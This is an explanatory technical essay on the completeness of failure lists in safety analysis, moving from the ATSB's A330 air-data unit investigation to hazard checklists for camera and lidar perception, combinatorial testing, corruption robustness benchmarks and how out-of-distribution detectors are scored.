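The ATSB thought the engineers would probably have found the problem if they had instead examined the effect of every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially during the transitions between modes. This method starts from the receiving algorithm and requires no knowledge of how an ADIRU fails. The ATSB considered it justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function, but not simple to apply to a whole flight control system.

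### How rare was the unlisted fault?

A third case occurred on 27 December 2008, in a different unit on another of the airline's A330s. The ATSB knew of only these three in more than 128 million hours of unit operation:

3 / 128,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit hour.

The FMEA had predicted undetected failures in one air data or inertial part at a rate of 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, about 300 times the rate of the unlisted fault. On these figures, the unlisted fault was rare enough to fit easily within the rate calculated from the listed faults.

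The comparison is rough. The count covers only one of the kinds of undetected failure included in the prediction. Unit hours also include time on the ground, although this explains at most a small part of the gap. With only three events, the true rate is also uncertain. If the events were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 7 × 10⁻⁸, or between 100 and 1,500 times below the prediction. Independence is doubtful because two of the three occurred in the same unit. The ATSB suspected that a small number of units had a marginal hardware weakness, which would make the risk much higher for those units than for the rest.

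Some events may also have gone unreported, since the manufacturers would probably not hear of a case if the unit then passed its ground test. In 2006 the unit passed, the airline returned the aircraft to service, and nobody investigated further until after the accident. However, this fault alone would have reached the predicted rate only if about 300 cases had occurred for each known one. Airbus searched the maintenance messages of 248 of the 397 A330s and A340s that had these units. It found the three known cases and one other candidate, which turned out to be unrelated.

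If we count only the fleet in which the three cases occurred, however, the rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ events per unit flight hour, a little under half the predicted rate. That fleet's aircraft flew 312,834 hours between 2003 and 2008, with three units each. Its rate is probably too high for LTN-101 units in general, because we picked the fleet that had the problem. But investigators also searched this fleet's records more closely than most, so fewer cases are likely to be missing.

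The fleet's records also provide rare evidence of how complete a list was. The ATSB counted 119 events with an air data or inertial fault message, including the three spike events. If all the others were of listed kinds, p was about 116/119, or 0.975. But the three spike events were the only ones that appeared to be undetected failures, so the list would have covered nearly all of the failures and none of the undetected ones. The numbers are small, and the search began with fault messages, so it would have missed a failure that produced no message. Most of the 116 other events also have no established cause, which makes 0.975 an optimistic guess.

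A monitor can detect a fault whose cause is unknown if the list includes its effect. Some LTN-101 units had another unexplained fault, known as "dozing", in which the unit stopped sending data until someone switched it off and on again. The manufacturer identified about 100 cases a year in 2008 and 2009 but never found the cause. The effect was a complete loss of output, which was on the list, and the receiving computers could easily detect it. Dozing was far more common than the spikes but had no effect on flight control.

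### What the one-in-a-billion figure depended on

The manufacturer had predicted 0.11 undetected "indeterminate" failures of angle of attack per million flight hours. The computers averaged units 1 and 2, so such a failure in either could matter. Together the two units would produce them at a rate of

2 × 0.11 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

This is 220 times Airbus's limit of 10⁻⁹ for the false pitch-down. To meet the limit, the computers had to block more than 99.5% of these failures. Airbus's assessment in effect assumed that they blocked all of them, which left simultaneous failures in two units as the only danger. This calculation is illustrative and not part of Airbus's assessment, but it shows how much the assessment depended on the claim that the algorithm could tolerate any failure of one unit.

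That claim was false, but as far as one can tell from the incomplete records, the accident did not disprove the predicted rate of undetected failures. The ATSB concluded that the units had met Airbus's requirements for reliability and undetected failures.

The pitch-down occurred once in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. European guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" event, so the aircraft met the certification requirement, but the observed rate was 36 times Airbus's own limit of 10⁻⁹. One event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the true rate had been exactly 10⁻⁹, there would still have been about a 3% chance of at least one pitch-down in that time. The stronger evidence against Airbus's figure is the discovery of a route to the pitch-down that the calculation had left out.

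Three years earlier, on 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying 240 km north-west of Perth had pitched up without a command from the crew, with faulty airspeed indications and a stall warning. It had a single ADIRU with redundant components inside, and the unit's design and manufacturer were different from those on the A330. Two of the unit's accelerometers had failed, and a software design problem allowed it to treat data from one of them as valid. A failed accelerometer is an ordinary hardware fault that an FMEA is meant to list, but this upset, like the A330's, also required a flaw in the logic for handling bad data. In both cases, an analysis of hardware parts alone could not have revealed the whole problem. However, these are the only two upsets of civilian aircraft that the ATSB attributed to an ADIRU failure, so they are weak evidence of how often lists fall short.

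### Why analysts miss failure scenarios

The ATSB reviewed research on FMEA and FTA, the methods that Airbus and its supplier had used. Engineers developed both for hardware, and many experts doubt that they suit complex systems that rely on software. An FMEA also takes so long that it is often finished late in the design process. The manufacturer issued the LTN-101's FMEA in September 1992, nine months after the test flight that led Airbus to redesign the algorithm and two months before Airbus finished its final safety assessment.

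A fault tree can include combinations of failures, but an analyst has to think of them first. Leveson, a system safety researcher whom the ATSB cites, argued in 1995 that much of the effort in fault tree analysis goes into calculating probabilities, whereas most errors in hazard analysis come from failing to foresee how the hazard could arise. The A330 assessment fits her description, because it included the right hazard and gave it a very low probability but left out the way it happened.

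Joshi and colleagues, in a 2006 report for NASA that the ATSB quotes, wrote that different safety engineers often produce fault trees for the same system that differ in substantive ways. The engineers then settle on a final version through review and consensus. If FTA reliably produced complete results, competent engineers should arrive at much the same tree, so these differences are a reason to doubt that any one tree includes every scenario. They do not show what fraction of scenarios a typical tree omits.

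Review is a limited safeguard because a reviewer can check the failure rates in an FMEA's existing rows but will find it hard to spot a missing row. The ATSB found very little research on how safety analysts carry out FMEA or FTA, or on what leads them to make mistakes. It called for more research because these analysts, like pilots and maintenance staff, do safety-critical work.

Newer methods may help with part of the problem. In one, engineers build a formal model of the system, add failure modes, and have software search for combinations that violate a safety requirement. This can reveal consequences that a person would overlook, but someone still has to supply the failure modes. When the ATSB reported in 2011, such projects had concentrated on simple, permanent faults, and the ATSB doubted that they would have found two spikes a specific time apart.

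Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with potentially dangerous commands and works back to how the system might issue them. Early results suggested that it identified a larger number of hazardous scenarios than FTA did, though engineers had used and evaluated it very little by then. Starting from "the computers command nose-down when the wing is not stalled" would at least have directed attention to the algorithm. But Airbus's assessment had also started from that hazard, so starting there would not have guaranteed a different result.

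### What the manufacturers changed

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When the fault recurred on 27 December 2008, the crew shut down the unit's air data part after 28 seconds and the flight controls were unaffected. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, removing the 1.2-second holding period and adding a check that rejects a unit's air data if its angle of attack oscillates or behaves inconsistently. This check responds to the pattern of the data, so it can work even though the cause of the spikes remains unknown.

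Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed every other quantity from the ADIRUs. According to the ATSB (2011), the review considered the amplitude, duration and frequency of spikes, details that "indeterminate output" had left open, along with other patterns of incorrect data. As a result, Airbus changed how several quantities were processed and added the lessons to its guidance for system designers. Future designers will therefore have repeated spikes on their list, but the next unforeseen pattern may not resemble them.

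Northrop Grumman, which made the ADIRU, had a harder task because it did not know what to repair. The most direct test would have compared the data and labels the unit sent with those it should have sent. According to ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) fault detection*, versions of this test interfered with the unit's high-frequency tasks. The company instead made the wraparound test more sensitive. Two consecutive failures now count as a fault instead of three, and faults on two output lines are enough to shut down all transmissions from the affected part. The test still checks only the dummy word, so it will catch another spike event only if the fault also disturbs that word.

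## Can the conditions that defeat a camera or lidar be listed?

A vehicle's camera system can fail because something in the camera is broken, dirty or out of place and spoils the picture, or because the network that processes the picture misreads a good one. Engineers have tried to list the causes of both kinds of failure.

The dividing line is the point where raw data leave the sensor. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) draws the line there in its survey of lidar faults, leaving out the algorithms that later look for objects in the data. Analyzing faults within the sensor is much like the FMEA of an ADIRU.

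### Faults in the sensor itself

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did an FMEA of a car's front camera. They divided the camera into five components, worked out how each could fail and how that would affect the image, and then searched the literature for failures they had missed. They listed 26 failure modes.

| Component | Examples of failures | What happens to the picture |
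|---|---|---|
| Lens | Crack, dirt, raindrops, condensation, loss of focus | Lines, spots, halos or blur |
| Camera body | Water, overheating, electrical overload | No picture, or an altered one |
| Bayer filter (the mosaic of colour filters over the sensor) | Filter not working | Wrong colours |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, dust, banding | Black points, shadows or parallel lines |
| Image signal processor | No noise reduction, no correction of lens distortion, no response | Grainy or distorted picture, or none |

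Of the 26 camera failures, only water inside the camera and an image processor that stops responding always leave the vehicle without a picture. The other 24 can produce an altered picture, which is the camera's equivalent of wrong data marked as valid.

The entries for salt water, heat and electrical overload are open-ended. These conditions can alter the picture in so many ways that Ceccarelli and Secci refer to the rest of the list for the possible effects. Like "indeterminate output" on the ADIRU's list, these entries nominally cover many effects, but a tester must decide what "heat" does to the picture before injecting it.

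An FMEA normally rates the risk of each failure as well. Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data that would support credible ratings, so they measured harm instead. They wrote software that imitates the failures in ordinary photographs, in 130 configurations. They then ran six object detectors on altered street scenes from KITTI, a public set of images recorded from a vehicle in Karlsruhe. They also injected failures into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. Some failures were dangerous and others almost negligible. These results rank the failures by severity but do not show how often each one occurs.

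The severity also depends on the network. One of the six detectors was trained on images with randomly altered brightness and contrast, and Ceccarelli and Secci conjecture that such training makes a detector more robust to similar camera faults. If so, the "effects" column of a camera FMEA holds only for a particular trained model, even though the "failure mode" column describes the hardware.

For lidar, Goelles and colleagues propose seven classes of fault:

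- a defective internal part, such as the transmitter or receiver;
- mechanical damage to the cover, such as a scratch or crack;
- a layer on the cover, such as dirt, ice or salt;
- a mounting problem, such as vibration or a change of position;
- a security attack, for instance with another laser;
- an unfavourable environment, such as fog, dust or strong light;
- crosstalk, in which the sensor picks up pulses from another vehicle's lidar.

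They then looked for research on each class and found 95 publications up to the end of 2019. Bad environmental conditions appeared in 46 of them, mounting problems in two, and mechanical damage to the cover in one. They also found little research on defective internal parts, which they attributed to manufacturers keeping their designs secret.

These counts measure what researchers have studied, so they cannot be used as weights in a coverage calculation. A fault that nobody studies may still be common. For example, none of the 95 publications dealt with a lidar that has changed position, but if a knock turns the sensor by 1°, every object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position. Each distance is still correct, so a range test would pass. A comparison with landmarks on a map could catch the error, and Goelles and colleagues consider this kind of check promising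 but in need of more research.

Grouping faults by effect can shorten the lidar list, as it did for the vane. Goelles and colleagues suggest classifying faults by their physics. Snow, dust, rain, smoke and fog all scatter the laser light, and which equations describe the scattering depends mainly on the size of the particles relative to the wavelength. A monitor that detects scattering might therefore catch several kinds of weather, including a mixture that nobody had listed.

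Goelles and colleagues call their lists of faults "certainly not complete". An analyst can still improve such a list in the same way as a list for an ADIRU, because cameras and lidars also have a fixed set of parts that mostly fail through known physics. Service experience could supply the missing failure rates, at least for faults that somebody notices.

Weather is hard to classify. Rain is on both hardware lists because drops on a lens spoil the picture. But rain also puts reflections on the road and umbrellas in front of faces, and these belong to the other list because a clean, dry camera records them accurately.

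### Listing difficult scenes with guide words

A scene has no parts list that an analyst could use to list the conditions that defeat a sensor. The analyst cannot list every possible image either, because even a small greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ different forms. The analyst therefore has to group images into kinds, such as "scenes with glare", and needs a method for thinking of the kinds.

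The most systematic attempt was *CV-HAZOP* (2015), in which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. In a HAZOP, a team divides a process into locations and chooses parameters that describe each one, such as the flow in a pipe. The team then combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and asks what each combination could mean and what harm might follow. Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP to FMEA and FTA because it suits systems that analysts initially know little about, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

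Their process is the path light takes from a source, through a medium such as air, to one or more objects and then to an observer, which is the camera. The camera turns the light into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way, and the team recorded each one at the location where the loss first occurs.

The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The medium has five parameters, including its transparency and the particles in it. Across all locations there are 52 parameters, which the team combined with 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on this. At least three people worked through each location, and the team then compared and discussed the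 results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. The final list had 947 entries, of which these are two, slightly reworded:

| | Glare | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Single object | Several objects together |
| Parameter | Reflectance | Positions |
| Guide word | As well as | Spatial periodic |
| Meaning | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | The objects stand in a regular arrangement |
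| Consequence | Diffuse reflection with highlights | Objects of the same kind form a geometric pattern |
| Hazard | Glare distorts recognition of the object | The algorithm confuses one object with another |

The first entry fits the wet tarmac in the runway example. A copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* also has entries for a light source directly visible to the camera, which can overexpose part of the image and cause reflections in the optics. A team with this list would probably have anticipated an evening approach into low sun.

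A HAZOP grid also has an advantage over an FMEA table, because an empty cell is easier to spot than a missing row. In the copy of the checklist, the cells for a light source whose position is "spatial periodic" contain only the word "MISSING", so any reader can try to fill them. But if nobody chose a parameter, its whole row is absent and the gap isn't visible in the grid.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) says the catalogue contains 1,469 risks. That is about half again as many as the total from four years earlier, but the two totals may count different things, because the checklist often gives one meaning several numbered rows, one for each consequence or risk.

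### How the list fared against real images

Zendel and colleagues tried the list out on stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The algorithm looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, which is called the disparity. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = (focal length × spacing of the cameras) / disparity.

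If two cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and are half a metre apart (both invented figures), a disparity of 7 pixels means a distance of 50 metres. If the algorithm is wrong by 2 pixels, it reports 39 or 70 metres. The "repetition" hazard can cause a much larger error. When the cameras face a row of identical fence posts, the algorithm may match a post in one image with its neighbour in the other.

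Six experts reviewed the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and 106 impossible to check from existing images. They then searched three public datasets for at least one example of each of the remaining 289.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
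| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The three datasets together would contain only 167 of the 289 hazards even if no hazard appeared in more than one, so at least 122 (42%) were in none of them. The missing hazards included many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. Researchers had been ranking stereo algorithms on these datasets for years, but a high rank could not have shown how an algorithm copes with those conditions.

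Next, the team tested whether the hazards it had found cause errors in stereo matching. The experts outlined each example of a hazard in the images. The team then ran six stereo algorithms and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels. The figures below are the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines divided by the share in the whole image. A value of 2 means that errors were twice as common inside the outlines as in the image overall.

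| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and they average about 1.6. As a control, the team moved boxes of the same size to random places in the images, and the algorithms did about as well inside them as on the whole image. So the position of the outlines mattered, not their size.

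The KITTI column is less reliable than the others. The team needed each pixel's true distance, which KITTI's makers had measured with a laser scanner, but reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials defeat laser scanners too. True distances were available for 46% of KITTI's pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines, so some of the worst errors may not have been counted.

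The experiment is good evidence that the listed hazards are real, but much weaker evidence about p, the probability that a failure is of a listed kind. To estimate p, the team would have had to calculate what share of all the pixels that an algorithm got wrong fell within a listed hazard. It could not do this with its annotations, because the experts had marked only one example of most hazards and left other occurrences unmarked.

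All six algorithms also follow rules that people wrote. An engineer can work out from those rules that a blank wall will cause trouble, because matching needs texture. The rules of a trained network are not written down, so this kind of reasoning is much less dependable.

### Treating the learning process as the system

One response is to analyse how the network was developed. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP to an underwater robot that uses a neural network to find its dock. The analysis covers three levels: the whole robot, the steps engineers take to produce the network, and the layers inside it.

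The middle level is the most novel. Its locations include data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings, and deployment. Old guide words take on new meanings there, so "less" refers to an amount of data. Qi and colleagues also added new guide words, such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". Applying "wrong" to labelling, for example, gives the hazard "low prediction accuracy". The cause is a person labelling images incorrectly, and one remedy is to check a sample of the labels.

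Development steps are easier to list than scenes because their number is limited and the team that carried them out can say what they were. The method therefore has some of the advantage that a parts list provides for the ADIRU.

The ADIRU's FMEA traced each broken part to a particular wrong output, which a designer could test a monitor against. The effect "low prediction accuracy" does not specify which images the network will misread or how, so a tester has no specific fault to inject. Qi and colleagues sketch a probabilistic model to link causes across the levels, but its probabilities are only illustrative. They also concede that the choice of guide words is quite subjective. Two experts may describe the same cause with different words, and the proposed way of linking the levels then fails. They did not compare their results with an independent list or with failures in service, so their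 case study illustrates the method but does not measure how much it finds.

### A hazard depends on what the network has learned

A stuck vane is a failure in any aircraft, but whether snow is a hazard for a pedestrian detector depends on the detector's training data. Snow is a hazard for a detector trained on summer images, but it may be harmless to one trained on both summer and winter images. Some checklist entries make this dependence explicit. In one, a light source in an unexpected position will reduce detection if the algorithm was trained on old scenes. In another, a skewed colour spectrum can cause missed detections because the environment differs from the training environment. Nobody can tell whether these entries apply to a detector without knowing its training data.

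Retraining therefore changes the list. If a developer adds snow scenes to the training set, the snow hazard may disappear, but the network may also make new mistakes. An FMEA also changes when a manufacturer redesigns a circuit, but the drawings show which rows to revise. Retraining may change most of the network's weights, and no drawing connects a weight with a kind of scene.

The world also changes. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of new vehicle models whose appearance the network has never been exposed to. A network that had no hazards at release could acquire some without being modified.

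Willers and colleagues at Bosch also point out that people describe scenes by their meaning, such as daylight, weather and objects, whereas a network learns correlations between pixel values. Two images that look like the same situation to an analyst may be very different inputs for the network. They conclude that a list of semantic factors is likely to be incomplete, and that analysts can hardly identify in advance which rare situations will be critical for a given network.

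This weakens the reasoning behind tests based on the list. Zendel and colleagues treat each hazard as a class of equivalent images and propose testing one representative of each. This works if an algorithm that handles one image of glare will handle the others. Engineers make the same assumption when they inject one frozen value and conclude that the monitor catches frozen values in general. They have good reason to assume this for a vane, because the monitor's rule is known and applies to any constant, but for a network it is a guess. A later version of the test could include many images of each hazard at increasing strength, but the tester would still choose them by their meaning.

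As a partial remedy, Willers and colleagues suggest that developers first specify the scenes by meaning, then examine the raw data with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short set of numbers. Images with similar raw data should end up close together, and sparsely filled regions would point to cases the semantic list had missed. This could find gaps between the images a developer already has, but it seems much less likely to find a kind of scene that lies outside all of them.

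The checklist has entries that nominally cover such scenes, such as "Trained model is not covering enough variants of a task". A dog on the runway, an unfamiliar vehicle and glare at an unusual angle would all qualify if the network misread them. With this entry the list is arguably complete and p is close to 1, but only in the way that "indeterminate output" made the ADIRU's list complete, and a tester can't use the entry to work out which images to try.

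### Nobody can look up how often a scene defeats a network

The ADIRU's manufacturer took failure rates for capacitors and memory chips from a handbook. No handbook could give a rate for glare, because the rate has two factors:

rate of failures from a condition = how often the condition occurs × the probability of an error when it does.

Weather records may give the frequency of fog at a given airport. The developer has to test each network to find how often it fails in fog, and test it again after retraining. If, to use invented figures, there were fog on 2% of approaches and the network misplaced the runway on one foggy approach in 200, fog would cause one failure in 10,000 approaches. For many entries on the list, even the frequency of the condition is unknown, since nobody records how often a camera sees regularly spaced objects.

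c_listed is an average weighted by rates, so it cannot be calculated without them. To illustrate their measure, Zendel and colleagues give the example of a dataset that tests 70% of all relevant hazards. That figure is the share of the list that the dataset contains, with rare and common hazards counted equally. It is useful, but it measures neither detection coverage nor list completeness. A network could pass the tests for that 70% while a single hazard in the other 30% causes most of its errors in service.

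Kuwajima and colleagues, who work at the car parts maker Denso, propose writing the weights into the specification. In their example, 40% of driving takes place in fine weather by day, 30% in fine weather at night, 20% in rain by day and 10% in rain at night. Each of the four cases has its own required accuracy for pedestrians and for vehicles. A developer can check these figures against traffic and weather records, so this improves on counting hazards equally, but the example has only two factors with two values each.

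### Conditions combine

The runway failure came from a low sun and a wet surface together, and either might have been harmless alone. The checklist allows for such combinations in places. For several light sources in a periodic arrangement, for example, it states only that the hazards depend on the combined parameters.

Suppose a team describes its operating domain with twenty factors, such as sun height, surface wetness and the condition of the runway markings, and gives each factor five levels. The number of combinations is

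5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³.

At a thousand images a second, testing one image of each would take about 3,000 years. The number of pairs of values is far smaller. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and two factors with five levels each can combine in 25 ways, so there are

190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs of values.

Combinatorial coverage uses this difference by requiring only that every small group of values, here every pair, appear together in at least one test. Kuwajima and colleagues mention quantitative projection coverage, a measure based on the same idea, as a way around the combinatorial explosion.

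The number of tests is modest because each scene has a value for all twenty factors and so contains 190 pairs at once. Covering all 4,750 pairs takes at least 4,750 / 190 = 25 scenes. A scene with randomly chosen values contains any given pair with probability 1/25, so some scene always contains at least 1/25 of the pairs still missing. If the tester picks such a scene each time, at most 4,750 × (24/25)ⁿ pairs remain after n scenes. This falls below one at n = 208, so 208 scenes are always enough, provided that every combination is physically possible.

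If a single listed value, or two together, always made the network fail, these tests would reveal it. That is worth knowing, and an ordinary collection of test images may not provide it. But failures that require three conditions can slip through. Four scenes are enough to cover every pair of values for three factors with two levels each:

| Scene | Sun | Tarmac | Markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Wet | Fresh |
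| 2 | Low | Dry | Worn |
| 3 | High | Wet | Worn |
| 4 | High | Dry | Fresh |

The tests include every pair of low sun, wet tarmac and worn markings, but never all three together. A network that failed only on that combination would pass. The tester could require every combination of three values instead, but twenty factors with five levels each have 142,500 of those, and a failure might depend on four values occurring together.

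The word "always" matters too. If low sun on wet tarmac misled the network in one image out of 200, a single test image would have a 0.5% chance of exposing the problem. A tester would need about 600 images of that pair to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Doing the same for all 4,750 pairs would take at least 15,000 images, which is feasible, especially in simulation. The tests still wouldn't show what share of errors in service comes from each pair, because they deliberately include rare pairs as well as common ones.

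No number of tests can compensate for a missing factor. If nobody thought of dogs, a test suite can cover 100% of the pairs without including a dog. Combinatorial testing, like fault injection on the ADIRU, improves the evidence for c_listed but does not change p.

### What such a list is good for

These lists are easier to defend as checklists. Zendel and colleagues offer theirs mainly as a tool for judging and improving test datasets. They do not consider it final and plan to add lessons from testing and from systems in operation. It has already helped by exposing a large gap in three widely used datasets. When a team cannot find a listed hazard in its data, the entry also gives it a rough specification for the next test image.

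The realistic alternative to an incomplete list is often no list. A developer without a list will test the conditions that come to mind, probably the ones that caused trouble last time. The classical lists were also incomplete, but the ADIRU's FMEA was still worth having because engineers used it to look for thousands of ordinary faults in a definite order. Developers can use a scene list in the same way to check for glare, fog and repetition. This takes some work, including discarding the entries that do not apply, which for stereo vision were more than half.

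Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger make the bolder suggestion of replacing a million kilometres of test driving with the right 100. This is probably a sound way to find listed weaknesses quickly. But a million kilometres of ordinary driving would also include unlisted hazards, roughly as often as they occur, whereas the selected 100 kilometres contain what somebody thought to select. Willers and colleagues raise the related statistical objection that a test score predicts performance in service only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service, and deliberately adding rare scenes breaks that condition. They mention keeping such scenes in a separate dataset, but this does not solve the problem of knowing which scenes to put in it.

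For the runway camera, a team could keep two sets of test images. The first would follow the checklist, with several images for each relevant hazard and each pair of conditions, and the team would report the OOD detector's catch rate separately for each entry. The second would be a random sample of real approaches. Any error in the random sample that matched no checklist entry would be direct evidence about p, and the team could add its cause to the list if it could identify it.

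## Does catching the listed shifts predict catching the others?

A gap in the list would do little harm if a monitor caught unlisted failures as often as listed ones. When c_unlisted equals c_listed, total coverage does not depend on p, the completeness of the list, and the test result applies to all failures, foreseen or not. A vane's monitor is unlikely to meet this condition, because engineers write each check with particular faults in mind. An OOD detector seems more likely to meet it, because nobody programs fog or glare into it and, in principle, anything unusual should raise its score.

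Developers test such a detector on shifts they have chosen, much as engineers test a vane's monitor by injecting faults. Researchers can repeat the test on different kinds of shifts to check whether the result still holds.

### How researchers score a detector

A tester runs the detector on ordinary images, which resemble the training data, and on shifted ones. The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to rate shifted images as more normal than ordinary ones.

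Suppose 20 ordinary runway images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of 20 foggy images, 17 score above 20 and the other three score 16.5, 8.5 and 3.5. (All these figures are invented.) There are 400 pairs of one foggy and one ordinary image. The 17 high scorers win all 340 of their pairs, and the other three win 16, 8 and 3, so

AUROC = (340 + 16 + 8 + 3) / 400 ≈ 92%.

A working monitor also needs a threshold. Many papers report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. The detector catches 19 of the 20 foggy images only if the threshold is no higher than 8.5, and at 8.5 it also flags 12 of the 20 ordinary images. The false alarm rate is therefore 60%, even though the AUROC is above 90%. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) note in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that names for this quantity vary because some researchers count ordinary images as the positive class. Other papers fix the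 false alarm rate and report the detection rate. If this detector may flag only one of the 20 ordinary images, it catches 17 of the foggy ones, or 85%.

The tester fixes the 95% in FPR@95 by choosing the threshold that catches 95% of one set of shifted images. Suppose the team keeps that threshold at 8.5 and the camera then encounters glare. If ten of 20 glare images score above 20 and the other ten score 5.5, the detector catches half. A researcher computing FPR@95 for glare would lower the threshold to 5.5 and report 75% false alarms. The team cannot make that adjustment in flight for a shift that nobody has identified yet.

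### Fifteen corruptions and ten new ones

The clearest experiment on carry-over tested the networks themselves, without a monitor. It used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection in 1,000 classes, and altered them with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial weather and digital distortions, at five strengths each. A network is robust to a corruption if it still classifies the altered photographs correctly.

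Networks improved greatly on this benchmark, largely through data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach. Researchers leave the 15 test corruptions out of the training set to keep the test fair.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that that precaution may be too weak. They trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which look much like motion blur. When tested on actual motion blur, which was not in the training set, these networks did far better than one trained on clean images. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the one trained on clean images.

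To measure such resemblance, they recorded how each alteration changes a network's internal description of an image, averaged over many images. They defined the distance from a training scheme to a corruption as the gap between the corruption's average effect and that of the most similar training alteration. Across all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, errors rose clearly with distance for 12 of the 15 corruptions (a rank correlation above 0.6). A few similar examples were enough to keep errors low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

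They then invented 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, choosing strengths at which an ordinary network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new corruptions.

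| Training method | 15 original types | 10 new types | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

(The last three networks had different training settings, so their percentages are rougher.)

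Every method still beat ordinary training on the new types, so some of the robustness was general. But scores on the original benchmark were a poor guide to how much. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were nearly tied on the 15 original types, but on the new types AugMix kept more than half of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds patches of random noise to training images, which helps mainly with corruptions that resemble noise.

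The averages on the new set also depend on which corruption types it includes. Without two of the ten types, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. The best network in the table reduced errors by 31 points on one new type of noise but by only about 2 on another corruption, "inverse sparkles". Mintun and colleagues mention glare as an example of a dissimilar corruption that might cause a driving system with good benchmark results to fail.

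Synthetic corruptions are still the easier case in a related problem, estimating a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, including synthetic corruptions, but none was reliable across the complex shifts found in real data.

### The best detector depends on the shift

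One common kind of detector flags an image when the network's confidence in its top answer, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is low. Another common kind measures how far the network's internal representation of the image lies from those of the training images. A widely used version, the Mahalanobis detector, measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training data spread in each direction.

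Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets to show how each kind of detector can fail even when it works as designed. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the classes. The network assigns them very high confidence, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance detector has 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary and near a few stray training points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% on this dataset, while the distance detector has 32.5%.

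They also ran four detectors on 16 pairs of real image collections, each pairing an ordinary collection with a shifted one. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 pairs, but on only seven when they trained the networks on a tenth of the data. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs in either setting. They concluded that OOD detection may be too broad a problem for any method to be consistently best.

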